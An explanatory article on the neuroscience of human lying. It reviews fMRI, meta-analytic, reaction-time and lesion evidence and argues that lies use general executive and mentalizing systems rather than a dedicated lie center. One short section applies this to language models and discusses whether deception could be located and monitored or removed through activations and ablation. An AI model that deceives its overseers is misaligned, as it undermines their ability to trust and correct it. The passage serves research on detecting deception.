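# The neuroscience of human lying and the absence of a dedicated lie center

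## What a lie center would be, and how one would look for it

Neuroscientists who study lying want to know what happens in the brain when a person says something they believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. The first brain scans of people lying appeared in the early 2000s, and by January 2007 the MIT neuroscientist Kanwisher could list ten peer-reviewed studies in *The Use of fMRI in Lie Detection*. Two companies had already begun to sell lie detection by brain scan. One of them, Cephos, claimed on its website that lying activates "specific, discrete parts of the brain". The idea behind that claim is that the brain has a "deception center", a possibility the science journalist Ganguli raised as a question in *Anatomy of Lying*.

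The evidence mostly suggests that the brain has no dedicated lie center. People appear to lie using brain systems that they also use for honest thought: executive control (the processes that keep behavior on a goal), mentalizing (working out what another person believes, wants or expects), and the weighing of gain against honesty. But the answer depends largely on how one defines "lie" and "center".

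### Lies, deception and sincere falsehoods

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The other person need not believe the statement, and the statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, but the prisoner has still lied.

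To deceive is to intentionally cause a belief that one knows or thinks is false, so a lie that nobody believes is not deception. People can also deceive without lying, by wearing a police uniform as a disguise, keeping quiet, or choosing a true statement that misleads. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

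Experimenters can reproduce this difference in the laboratory. In *Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context*, 23 participants took an average of 2.57 seconds to tell the plain truth, 2.82 seconds to deceive with a lie and 3.09 seconds to deceive with a true statement. Both kinds of deception were reliably slower than plain truth, but the difference between the two kinds could have been due to chance. So at least some of the extra work in lying may come from trying to mislead someone, whether or not the words are false.

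A person who passes on a false report in good faith is mistaken. A person with a false memory is also making an honest error, but may seem to recall the thing in detail. In the standard laboratory procedure, the experimenter reads out a list of related words, such as bed, rest and dream, but leaves out the obvious one, sleep. Many people later remember hearing the missing word. According to *True and False DRM Memories*, some even report that a male or female voice spoke it. They don't sense that they are answering untruthfully. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* compared true answers, instructed lies and false memories in the same people, which few researchers have tried.

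Confabulation looks more like lying from the outside. Here the word means false or groundless statements that patients with brain damage make sincerely. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, whose memory failed after damage to his frontal lobes. Henry said correctly that he was married with four children, but then said he had been married for four months, when it had been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said they were adopted. Henry believed this explanation, though a liar might have given the same one to hide the inconsistency.

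Such patients' actions can show their sincerity better than their words. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who thought she worked at the clinic where she was a patient, and who kept walking out of therapy sessions to see patients of her own. Schnider reports that every known patient of this type with a well-defined injury had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or to regions directly connected with it. This is a fairly precise link between a place in the brain and false statements, but it has nothing to do with lying. A study that only counted false statements would not distinguish these patients from liars.

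### Lies on instruction and lies by choice

Most experiments use instructed lies, false answers that participants give because the experimenter asks for them. In a 2005 study that Kanwisher describes, Kozel and colleagues told each participant to "steal" a ring or a watch and put it in a locker. In the scanner, the participant then answered questions about both objects as if they had taken neither, so denying the theft of one was a lie and denying the theft of the other was true. The researchers promised $50 to anyone whose lies a second investigator could not pick out from the scans.

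Kanwisher objects that a false answer given on instruction "isn't a lie, and it's not deception", because the participant is only doing as told. On the traditional definition she has a point, because when the person asking already knows the truth, the participant isn't trying to make anyone believe something false. Some philosophers would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a student who denies cheating to a dean who plainly knows otherwise, which several writers count as a lie although the student expects to fool no one. The $50 prize brings the ring-or-watch task somewhat nearer to real deception because there is now an investigator to fool, although the lie is still not the participant's own idea.

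A spontaneous lie is one that the participant chooses to tell, usually for gain. In *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex*, participants played a game in the scanner and were free to lie or tell the truth, sometimes to their own advantage and sometimes to the other player's. They told more selfish lies when the game had gone badly for them, and fewer when their reputation was at risk. Instructed lies cannot show what affects the choice to lie, because the experimenter makes that choice.

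Most studies of lying use instructed lies for practical reasons. *Telling Lies* notes that telling people when to lie is much easier than letting them choose, and reports finding only a few papers on how people decide. With instructed lies, the experimenter sets the number of lies and knows which answers are lies. When people choose for themselves, some hardly lie at all, and those who do may differ from the rest in other ways.

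Another difficulty is that lies may not all be one kind of thing. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* compares "Of course I remember you" with "No, I didn't kill him" and suggests that the two may differ in the brain as much as they do morally. A region dedicated to lying would have to support both.

### Three claims about a region

People who speak of a lie center may have any of three claims in mind.

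- The activity claim: some region is more active when people lie than when they tell the truth.
- The necessity claim: people cannot lie, or cannot lie properly, without some region.
- The dedication claim: some region serves lying and little else, so that its loss would take away lying and leave honest abilities alone.

Only the dedication claim describes a lie center. The other two could both be true of a region that people regularly use for honest purposes. Speech muscles, for example, are active during a spoken lie and necessary for it, but people also use them to tell the truth.

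Researchers usually test the activity claim with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Marcus Raichle explains the method in a chapter of Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues' *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (2009). When a patch of brain becomes busier, more blood flows to it and brings more oxygen than the tissue uses. Hemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs a magnetic field only when it has lost its oxygen, so the scanner's signal rises a little where the blood is richer in oxygen. fMRI therefore measures neural activity indirectly, and the blood responds over seconds while neurons fire in thousandths of a second.

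The whole brain is active all the time, so researchers learn little from a single image. Instead, they subtract activity in one condition from activity in another. In Raichle's example, they look for the areas involved in reading aloud by scanning people as they read words aloud, scanning them again as they look at words silently, and subtracting the second scan from the first. One person's difference image is noisy, so they average the images across a group. In studies of lying, they usually subtract activity during true answers from activity during lies in the same task, which is called the lie-minus-truth contrast.

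A subtraction isolates lying only if lying is the sole difference between the conditions, which is hard to arrange. In the ring-or-watch task, the participant denies taking either object, so the two answers match well, but the participant has handled only one object and may react to it for that reason. Kanwisher found a worse mismatch in a 2005 study by Langleben and colleagues, whose participants denied holding one playing card and admitted holding another. The admitted card was the only one that called for a "yes", and it came up in 24 of 432 trials. Participants were in effect watching for a rare card, so the contrast between lie and truth was largely one between a routine "no" and an unusual "yes".

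*Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* points out that a region's activity during a mental process does not justify inferring the process from the activity. This limit applies even to a clean subtraction. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a region is active in 90 percent of lies and 60 percent of difficult honest answers, and a person gives equal numbers of each. If the region is active, the probability that the answer is a lie is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent, compared with 50 percent before the scan. This calculation requires the figure for difficult honest answers, which a lie-minus-truth contrast with easy truths does not supply.

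### Damage, stimulation and the double dissociation

To test the necessity claim, researchers have to see what happens when the region is disturbed. *Methods matter* describes the usual order of work, in which researchers first show that activity in a region changes with a behavior, then disturb the region and see whether the behavior changes. They can study patients with lesions, which are areas of damage from strokes, tumors or injuries. They can also use brain stimulation, holding a magnetic coil or electrodes against a healthy volunteer's scalp to briefly change activity in the cortex beneath, and compare the same person's behavior with and without the stimulation.

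Both lesion and stimulation studies can be hard to interpret. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* lists familiar problems with lesions, including that it is difficult to infer a function from individual patients and that an injured brain can reorganize itself. If a patient lies as well as before after a lesion, that may only be because other regions have taken over. Stimulation reaches the surface of the brain more easily than its depths, and its effects can spread. Studies of lying have the further problem that people who lie less often after damage or stimulation may have lost some of the ability, or may just be less willing. A task that instructs people to lie is the better test of ability, while one that lets them lie spontaneously is the better test of willingness.

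Even if damage to a region did stop people from lying, that would show only that the region is necessary for lying, not that it is dedicated to it. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on similar grounds, arguing that they can show an area is necessary for a function even if the area takes part in many others. It says their main contribution has been to separate mental functions from one another, which is different from finding specialized areas.

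The classic evidence that a brain area is dedicated to lying is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area abolishes lying but spares some honest task, and damage to another area does the reverse. The first finding alone is weak evidence because lying may be the harder task, in which case a mild injury almost anywhere could impair it first. A patient who can still lie but can't do the honest task rules out that explanation, because the injury has spared the supposedly harder task.

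How informative the result is depends on which honest tasks the patient is given. Showing that a patient who cannot lie can still name colors is not useful. Ganguli describes a liar as having to invent a falsehood and suppress the truth while keeping both in mind. The honest tasks should make the same demands by requiring the patient to hold back a ready answer, keep two versions of events apart, and predict what a listener will conclude. If the patient fails those too, the damaged region serves whatever lying and the honest tasks have in common.

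Face recognition shows what success might look like. Some patients lose the ability to recognize faces but can still read, and others show the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. Robotham and Starrfelt (2017), in *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury*, report that some doubt even this textbook case because they suspect that the tests of the "preserved" ability were too easy to reveal a deficit. The same suspicion would apply to any patient who supposedly could not lie but was otherwise normal. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* discusses a more general objection. The double dissociation is often said to presuppose that the mind consists of separate modules, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

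Brain imaging of face perception also gives a useful standard. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds most strongly when people look at faces, and another area responds most to places. Kanwisher and a colleague asked volunteers to imagine a famous face or a familiar place every twelve seconds. Kanwisher could tell which they were imagining in over 80 percent of trials from the activity of those two areas alone, because earlier work had shown what the areas respond to and what they mostly ignore. A dedicated region can also consist of separate parts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, found two separate face regions in about 69 percent of the hemispheres they examined.

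### A region or a pattern

Brain scans can distinguish lies from truths even if there is no lie center. In the ring-or-watch study, Kozel and colleagues used half of their participants to find seven clusters that were more active during lies, kept the three or four that best separated lies from truths, and tested them on the other half. They correctly identified the lie for 90 percent of those people, though they knew in advance that one of the two sets of answers was false, which made the task easier. This result could occur even if none of those clusters were specific to lying. If a lie requires memory, restraint and attention to the listener together, while most honest answers require only one of these at a time, the combination may distinguish lies even though each region is performing an ordinary function.

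A pattern spread over several regions could in principle be dedicated to lying too. *From Action to Cognition* points out that the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made mental modules famous, never required a module to occupy a single, bounded place. A scattered system that people used only for lying would not be a lie center in the sense used here, but it would be nearly as remarkable. To show that one existed, researchers would have to look for the same pattern in equally demanding honest tasks and not find it.

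### The same question about language models

People who want to find or remove deception in artificial intelligence face a version of this problem, which leads some of them to ask about the brain. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, turns text into numbers and processes them in a series of steps called layers. Within the layers, units called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. Researchers with access to the model can record all the numbers it computes along the way, called activations, whereas no scanner can record every neuron in a brain. They can also switch off a head or a whole layer and run the same text again. This is called ablation, and it resembles a brain lesion, except that the researcher chooses exactly what to remove and can restore it afterwards. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* applies this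 lesion logic to an artificial network, and notes that neuroscientists have mostly disturbed one element at a time, which can mislead when two elements can do the same job. If a few heads in a language model produced the lies and did little else, developers could monitor them or remove them with little other damage. But if the model lies with the same components it needs for honest answers, removing them would damage those answers too. Researchers have also looked hard for a part of the human brain that produces lies, so their findings are a natural first guess about models, though the guess may be a poor one.

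## What brain scans show when people lie

### The first studies

The first fMRI studies of lying were small and told participants when to lie. In *Behavioural and functional anatomical correlates of deception in humans* (2001), Spence's team used a computer to question 30 volunteers outside the scanner and 10 inside it about things they had recently done. The volunteers answered yes or no, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. According to *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021), Spence's team expected two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, to be more active during lies. They expected this in the lower part because liars have to hold back the truth, and in the upper outer part, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), because liars have to come up with something else to say.

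The first prediction held. During lies, activity rose on both sides of the brain in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the lower outer part of the prefrontal cortex. It also rose in the anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and in premotor and parietal areas. Meier and colleagues do not list the DLPFC among these regions.

In *Brain Activity during Simulated Deception* (2002), Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues asked each participant to choose one of three sealed envelopes and hide the card inside it in a pocket. Participants didn't know that all three envelopes held a five of clubs and a $20 bill. They could keep the money if they concealed the card from a "computer" that would analyze their brain activity. In the scanner, they falsely denied having the five of clubs and truthfully denied having the two of hearts. Each card appeared 16 times and called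 for a "no", so the two answers were better matched than in the 2005 card study that Kanwisher criticized. However, the five of clubs was also the card that participants had memorized and were carrying.

Langleben and colleagues analyzed scans of 18 people and found two areas that were more active when people lied. One ran from the left anterior cingulate to the right superior frontal gyrus, a ridge along the top of the frontal lobe. The other lay around the left motor cortex and reached back into the parietal lobe. No area was more active when people told the truth. The researchers took this as a sign that telling the truth is the brain's baseline and that lying means suppressing it. They suggested that the motor activity might come from the extra effort of steering the right thumb to the correct button. If so, that activity has more to do with how people answered than with deception.

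In *Neural correlates of different types of deception* (2003), Ganis and colleagues scanned ten people as they told the truth, lied from an alternative story they had memorized, or made up unconnected lies on the spot. They called the unrehearsed lies "spontaneous", although the participants were still lying on instruction. Both kinds of lie produced more activity than the truth at the very front of the prefrontal cortex, in the parahippocampal gyrus (which is involved in memory), in the right precuneus and in the left cerebellum. The rehearsed lies produced more activity than the unrehearsed ones at the front of the right frontal lobe, and the unrehearsed lies produced more in the anterior cingulate and visual cortex. Ganis and colleagues concluded that different kinds of deception rely at least partly on different networks.

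These three maps overlap only in part. The anterior cingulate appears in all of them in some form, but the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex stands out only in Spence's map, and the parahippocampal gyrus only in the map from Ganis and colleagues. The studies had so few participants that it is hard to tell which differences come from the tasks and which from chance.

### How researchers pool many scans

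Researchers use activation likelihood estimation, or ALE, to find where many small studies agree. They start with the peaks each study reports, the points where brain activity differed most between lying and telling the truth. Each peak has three coordinates on a standard brain. For example, (−34, 24, 0) is 34 millimeters left of the midline, 24 millimeters forward of a fixed origin, and level with it.

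A reported peak is only an estimate of where the activity was, because people's brains differ in shape and a small group gives an imprecise average. ALE therefore replaces each peak with a blob of probability that is highest at the reported point and falls off around it in a bell curve. The smaller the study, the wider and lower the blob. The software then merges all the blobs from one contrast into a "modelled activation" map, which gives each point in the brain a value, MA. This value is roughly the probability that the contrast really had a peak there.

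The next step combines the maps from all the contrasts. At each point, the score is

ALE = 1 − ∏(1 − MAᵢ)

where i runs over the contrasts and ∏ means that the terms are multiplied together. Each term (1 − MAᵢ) is the probability that contrast i had no peak at that point. Their product is the probability that none of the contrasts did, so the score is the probability that at least one did. Suppose three studies have values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005 at some point. The score is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995), or about 0.035.

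A score of 0.035 alone doesn't show whether the studies agree, since some peaks will fall close together by chance. The software therefore scatters the same number of peaks at random through the brain, recalculates the scores, and repeats this thousands of times. Researchers keep a cluster of high-scoring points only if random scattering rarely produces one as large.

The method uses the positions of peaks but not the size of the differences, so a faint effect can count as much as a strong one. A study that found no difference between lies and truths has no peaks, so it drops out of the analysis. The formula also treats contrasts as independent, although a single study often reports several from the same people.

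### From Christ's map to Yu's

In *The contributions of prefrontal cortex and executive control to deception*, Christ, Van Essen and colleagues (2009) used activation likelihood estimation (ALE) to pool studies that compared lies with truths. They also made separate maps for three parts of executive control: working memory (keeping information in mind), inhibitory control and task switching. Of the 13 regions that were consistently more active during lies, 10 also appeared on the map for at least one of these ordinary abilities.

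The DLPFC and a posterior parietal region matched working memory alone. The ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the anterior insula (cortex folded deep inside the side of the brain) matched more than one ability. The inferior parietal lobule, which lies above and behind the ear, matched none of them on either side of the brain. Executive control therefore explains this region's involvement least well. Lisofsky and colleagues later explored the idea that it reflects the social side of lying.

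A later map of working memory shows how close the overlap is. *Meta‐analytic evidence for downregulation of the amygdala during working memory maintenance* pools studies of the two-back task, in which people watch a series of items and judge whether each one matches the item two places earlier. Nobody lies in this task, but the map's left insula peak, at (−32, 22, 0), is less than 3 millimeters from the peak for lying that Meier and colleagues report, at (−34, 24, 0). The two maps also have peaks within 5 millimeters of each other in the right insula and in both parietal lobes. The match may be less exact than these figures suggest, because the common coordinate systems can differ by several millimeters, but the peaks are clearly close together. However, the strongest parietal peaks for lying are one to two centimeters from those for working memory, nearer the side of the head. This fits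 Christ and colleagues' finding that part of the parietal activity has some other source.

By 2014 there were enough studies to pool 321 activation peaks, from 28 contrasts in 23 studies, into one map, counting each dataset only once. The active regions were familiar: the dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior insula, the inferior parietal lobule and the upper inner surface of the frontal lobes. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies. A lie center should appear more consistently than that, though small studies often miss real effects, so this is only weak evidence against one.

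In *Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory?*, Yu, Tao and colleagues compared lies with false memories. They pooled 61 contrasts between lies and truths, from 49 studies with 991 participants, and found ten clusters. They then pooled 32 contrasts between false and true recognition, from 28 studies with 484 participants, and found four.

The left superior frontal gyrus appeared on both maps. Four areas were more consistently active for lies than for false memories: the right superior temporal gyrus, the right insula, the left inferior parietal lobule and the right superior frontal gyrus. No area was more consistently active for false memories. The larger number of lying contrasts might have produced this result, so Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 32 lying contrasts chosen at random. All the areas except the right superior temporal gyrus still showed the difference.

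There is some evidence that fMRI can distinguish deception from false memory. One proposed explanation is that liars have to inhibit the true answer and switch to a false one, while people with false memories do not. If so, the extra brain activity during lying comes from executive control, and an honest task that required as much inhibition and switching might produce it too. The comparison separates lies only from false memories, which are a fairly effortless kind of honest error.

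The pooled studies also tested different people on different tasks. Yu and colleagues found only two fMRI studies that directly compared lies with false memories or honest errors in the same participants. In one, participants had more activity in the left middle frontal gyrus, among other places, when they lied that a word they had studied was new than when they falsely recognized a word. In the other, participants had more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, right cingulate cortex and left precuneus when they faked errors than when they answered correctly or made real mistakes. Both studies found extra frontal activity during lies, but in different parts of the frontal lobe.

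### Problems with the 2021 pool

Meier and colleagues used 977 peaks, many more than their predecessors, from 127 contrasts in 45 studies. They found seven clusters, one in the left superior frontal gyrus and the others in the left and right insula, supramarginal gyrus (part of the inferior parietal lobule) and middle frontal gyrus. They call the middle frontal clusters "medial" in the text but "middle" in their table of results, and the coordinates are at least 40 millimeters from the midline, on the outer surface of the brain.

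The published total of 2,836 participants seems too high, since no group in the list of studies has more than 48 people. Counting each group once gives 1,066 people, while counting it once for every contrast it contributed gives 2,835, one short of the published total. The pool therefore almost certainly contains about a thousand people, roughly as many as Yu and colleagues had.

Counting the same group of people more than once can also inflate scores on the map. Suppose a group has a modelled activation value of 0.02 at one point in the brain, and no other group contributes to the score there. If the researchers enter the group once, the score is 0.02. If they enter it as five separate contrasts with the same value, the score becomes 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096, although there is no new evidence. The contrasts from a single study usually differ somewhat, so the real inflation would be smaller.

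Some studies in the 2021 pool contributed many contrasts. Marchewka and colleagues tested 29 people, and the pool includes nine contrasts from their study, covering everyone together, men and women separately, and general and personal questions. These contrasts supplied 104 peaks, more than a tenth of the total. Yu and colleagues kept only the most relevant contrast when several depended on the same data, and they took 13 peaks from this study. Three studies with a total of 85 participants supplied a quarter of the peaks in the 2021 pool.

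Some of the tasks also did not involve lying. Meier and colleagues classify 26 of the 45 studies as instructed deception, 10 as natural deception, 1 as both and 8 as neither. In one of those eight, participants evaluated other people's lies. In another, they judged whether someone was lying, and in a third they tested whether a logical rule was false. These three studies supplied 67 of the 977 peaks. Even in studies where people lied, a few contrasts measured activity during honest answers when they should have subtracted it. One subtracts a control condition from dishonest and honest answers combined, so activity during honest answers contributes to the map of lying.

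These problems probably did not create the main pattern. Six of the seven clusters, all but the one in the right middle frontal gyrus, have a peak within 8 millimeters of one reported by Yu and colleagues, who chose their contrasts more strictly. This agreement shows that the result does not depend much on how researchers select contrasts from the same literature. It is not independent confirmation, because about 29 of the 45 studies are also in Yu and colleagues' pool.

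Meier and colleagues also asked whether the seven regions form a network specific to deception. For each region, they searched a database of more than 3,400 brain-imaging papers for experiments in which it was active, whatever the task, and looked for other regions that tended to be active in the same experiments. The seven regions strongly tended to be active together. Most experiments in the database have nothing to do with lying, so this method can show that the regions often work together but not that they form a network specific to deception.

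Meier and colleagues used a database to check which kinds of experiment activate the regions linked to lying unusually often. The left superior frontal gyrus was most strongly linked to attention and pressing buttons, the left insula to speech and word meaning, and the right insula to attention and pain. Most of the lying studies also had participants press buttons, but subtracting the activity during true answers should remove most of the button-related activity if participants pressed them the same way in both conditions. Meier and colleagues single out the supramarginal gyrus as a key region for the social side of deception, largely because other studies connect it with mentalizing.

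### Where the maps agree

The table below compares the four pooled maps. Neighboring areas share a row because research teams often give different names to almost the same spot. For instance, Yu and colleagues place a left-side peak in the superior temporal gyrus, less than 8 millimeters from one that Meier and colleagues place in the supramarginal gyrus.

| Region | Christ and colleagues | Pooled map of 2014 | Yu and colleagues | Meier and colleagues |
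|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insula and nearby inferior frontal gyrus | Both sides | Yes | Both sides | Both sides |
| Upper inner frontal lobe and anterior cingulate | Both sides | Yes | Both sides | Mainly left |
| Inferior parietal lobule, including supramarginal gyrus | Both sides | Yes | Both sides | Both sides |
| Outer frontal lobe (DLPFC or middle frontal gyrus) | Yes | Both sides | Left, and farther forward on both sides | Both sides |
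| Deep structures | Right thalamus | Not reported among the main regions | Right caudate | None |

The first four rows are good evidence that groups of people lying in laboratories tend to show more activity in these regions, across tasks as different as hiding a playing card, faking memory loss and breaking a promise in a game about money. The findings for the deep structures are much less consistent and may depend on which tasks the researchers happened to include.

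The maps are less informative about any particular person because they combine group averages. An ALE score is not the percentage of liars, or even of studies, that show activity at a point. The highest score on Meier and colleagues' map, 0.067, is far above chance given how the peaks are spread across the brain, but it does not mean that 6.7 percent of people use the region to lie or that someone with activity there has a 6.7 percent chance of lying.

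Agreement between studies also doesn't show that a region is dedicated to lying. If participants in most studies find lies harder than truths, or remember what they lie about more strongly, the effects of difficulty and memory will recur as reliably as any effect of deception. More studies of the same kind would make the shared pattern clearer without revealing its cause. Christ and colleagues' approach is more informative because they compared the map of lying with maps of other mental processes and found that most of it matched.

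*Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, which reports an attempt to disrupt lying with magnetic pulses, states that there is no "deception region" of the cortex and no "deception network", because deception is a family of behaviors that people produce with general abilities such as attention, working memory and mentalizing. The pooled maps fit this view well, but they cannot prove it. Langleben and colleagues, for example, blurred their scans over about 12 millimeters before comparing them, a standard step that makes different brains easier to average. At that scale, two neighboring groups of neurons, one active in lying and the other in working memory, could look like a single region. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to vary one demand of lying at a time and see whether the activity changes with it.

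## Holding back the truth and keeping two versions in mind

### One lie, step by step

Suppose a man skips work on Friday to go to the cinema, and when his boss asks on Monday where he was, he says he was ill at home. He has to remember the truth, hold it back, invent an alternative, and keep both versions in mind, then switch back to honest answers when the boss changes the subject. Researchers can study each of these steps separately because each also occurs in tasks that involve no lying.

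The truth seems to come to mind first. *Lying Takes Time* (2017), by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii remote toward one of two responses. When they lied, their arms first strayed further toward the true answer. Honest people also have to recall the truth before they answer, such as where they were on Friday.

Holding back the truth may require response inhibition. Researchers usually test this with the stop-signal task, which involves no lying. People press one button for a circle and another for a square, but must not press either if they hear a tone. It is less clear that liars stop themselves in the same way. Suchotzki and colleagues think there is good evidence that the true and false answers compete, but not that liars actively suppress the true one.

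*Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* reports two experiments that tested whether people suppress the truth when they lie. The researchers sorted people's answers from fastest to slowest and worked out how much extra time lying took in each part of the range. This extra time normally grows as answers get slower. Inhibition takes a moment to build up, so if liars use it, the extra time should stop growing among their slowest answers. This happened only in people whose lies took little extra time overall. The researchers treated that small increase as a sign of good inhibition, so they used the same response times to identify the good inhibitors and to test them. A separate measure of inhibition, such as the stop-signal task, would have been more convincing.

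The man also has to make up a story. In *Telling Lies*, lying added more time when people had two or three false answers to choose from than when they had only one. Writing the wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz takes similar work, but it isn't lying. A flat denial mostly avoids this step, because the only alternative to "yes" is "no".

While he talks, the man has to keep both the cinema and the illness in working memory so that he doesn't mention the film or contradict something his boss already knows. People use working memory in a similar way, without lying, in the reading span test, where they read several sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each.

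Finally, liars tell the truth most of the time, so they have to switch between lying and answering honestly. People make the same kind of switch when they sort cards by color and then by shape. Suchotzki and colleagues cite evidence that switching alone doesn't explain why lies are slower. People may also lose track of what they are supposed to be doing. In an experiment in *When deception becomes easy*, some groups had to lie more often than others. Participants took an average of 1,577 milliseconds to lie and 1,410 to tell the truth. On trials with a cue, the extra time for lying was about the same in every group. Without a cue, it depended on how often people had to lie, perhaps because those who rarely had to lie sometimes lost sight of the instruction.

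### How much longer lies take

Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies, with 3,307 participants in total, that used computers to time true and false answers. In the studies that reported average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The effect size, d, is the average difference between people's times for lies and truths, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. It was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means about 85 percent of people are slower when they lie.

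Liars are still hard to spot from response times. People who lie slowly also tend to tell the truth slowly, with a correlation of about 0.88 in most kinds of task. At that level, a d of 1.05 corresponds to only about half of the ordinary spread in speed between people, so a slow truth-teller can easily take longer than a quick liar.

How much lying slows responses also depends on the task. The slowdown averaged 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test, where people answer the same questions truthfully and falsely, with a color telling them when to lie. It averaged only 49 milliseconds in the Concealed Information Test, where people deny recognizing both familiar details, such as those of a mock crime, and unrelated items. Some of the slowdown in the second test may come from recognizing a detail rather than lying about it. The effect was about twice as large for important items, such as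 the person's own name (d = 1.60), as for trivial ones (d = 0.74). A test can therefore work well without measuring lying itself. *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* describes a mock-crime experiment in which response times to details of the crime correctly identified 89 percent of the guilty participants.

The gap in response time between lies and true answers was smaller when researchers told people to lie convincingly or to beat the test. In 17 further studies, researchers explained how the test worked or how to beat it, and the average effect fell to 0.13, which could have been due to chance. A smaller gap makes lies harder to detect, but it doesn't mean that lying had become easy. Motivated people may concentrate harder and lie more efficiently, or they may slow down their true answers to hide the difference.

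The effect of practice is less certain. One theory predicts that lies get easier with rehearsal, but earlier experiments had conflicting results, and Suchotzki and colleagues found no effect of the number of trials. The number of trials is a weak test of the theory, though, because answering many different questions is not much like rehearsing a single alibi.

Lies were not reliably faster than truths in any of the 114 studies. However, Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded Langleben's 2005 card experiment, in which lies were much faster than truths. The true answer in that experiment was the rare "yes" that Kanwisher criticized, and the effect of that unusual answer was several times larger than the usual effect of lying.

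Findings differ on whether the delay caused by lying depends on the kind of lie. In *Can You Catch a Liar?*, participants took 561 milliseconds to deny something true and 524 to affirm something false, and the false affirmations were no slower than honest answers to the same kind of question. In *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity*, Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005) found that lies were slower by a similar amount whichever type of response people gave, and whether or not they were prepared to deceive.

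In conversation, the difference in how quickly liars and truth-tellers answer almost disappears. Two older meta-analyses of interviews found effect sizes of only 0.02 and 0.13. Researchers had often timed the answers with stopwatches, and interviewees were under no pressure to be quick, so a difference of a tenth of a second could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Getting ready to lie

People often know they will have to lie before they know what they will have to say. If a detective begins, "Last Friday at 10 p.m. ...", a burglar can prepare to lie before hearing the rest of the question. Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons (2024) reproduced this situation with 44 students in *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution of deceptive behavior*. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through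 the scalp, millisecond by millisecond. A cross on a screen turned yellow or blue to tell the students whether to lie. After a short delay, they saw a word such as "chair" or "jacket" and classified it, truthfully or falsely, as furniture or clothing.

The cue to lie produced larger P2 and P3 waves, which are signs of attention, than the cue to tell the truth. During the delay before the word appeared, a slow wave that researchers associate with preparation was also larger before lies, and the alpha rhythm, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, was weaker. The weaker alpha rhythm suggests that parts of the cortex were getting ready to process the word. The students hadn't seen the word yet, so they could not be holding back a true answer. Some of the extra work of lying can therefore begin before the truth comes to mind. Once the word appeared, lies also produced a larger N400, a wave that Schnuerch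 and colleagues link to the effort of fitting a word's meaning into its context and suppressing competing meanings.

It is hard to tell how much of this has to do with lying, because the students lied on only 80 of the 400 trials. The researchers made lies rare on purpose, to match everyday life, but rare events attract attention and preparation even when nobody is lying. An equally rare cue to give a true answer in English instead of German might have produced much the same waves.

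### Patients who have trouble lying

If lying requires executive control, people with poor executive control should lie badly. Parkinson's disease offers one way to test this. The disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Patients often have executive difficulties as well as tremor and stiffness, and for about a century doctors have described them as unusually honest. *Do parkinsonian patients have trouble telling lies?* (Abe, Fujii and colleagues, 2009) investigated whether this honesty might come from difficulty with lying.

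One study compared 32 patients with 20 healthy people. According to Abe's *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, participants first studied 48 pictures, which the researchers then mixed with 48 new ones. Four people appeared on video in random order and asked whether the participant had seen each picture before. Participants had to lie to one of the four every time and tell the truth to the other three.

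The patients had more trouble giving false answers than the healthy group did. Abe and colleagues also scanned the patients at rest to measure how much glucose different parts of the brain used. Patients who had more trouble lying tended to have lower metabolism in the left DLPFC and in the right anterior prefrontal cortex, near the very front of the brain.

The researchers told everyone when to lie, so this result probably reflects ability more than willingness. But participants had to remember the picture, recognize the questioner, recall the rule for that person and reverse their answer, and patients could have failed at any of these steps. A useful comparison would be an honest task with the same structure, in which participants answered one of the four questioners truthfully but with a different pair of words.

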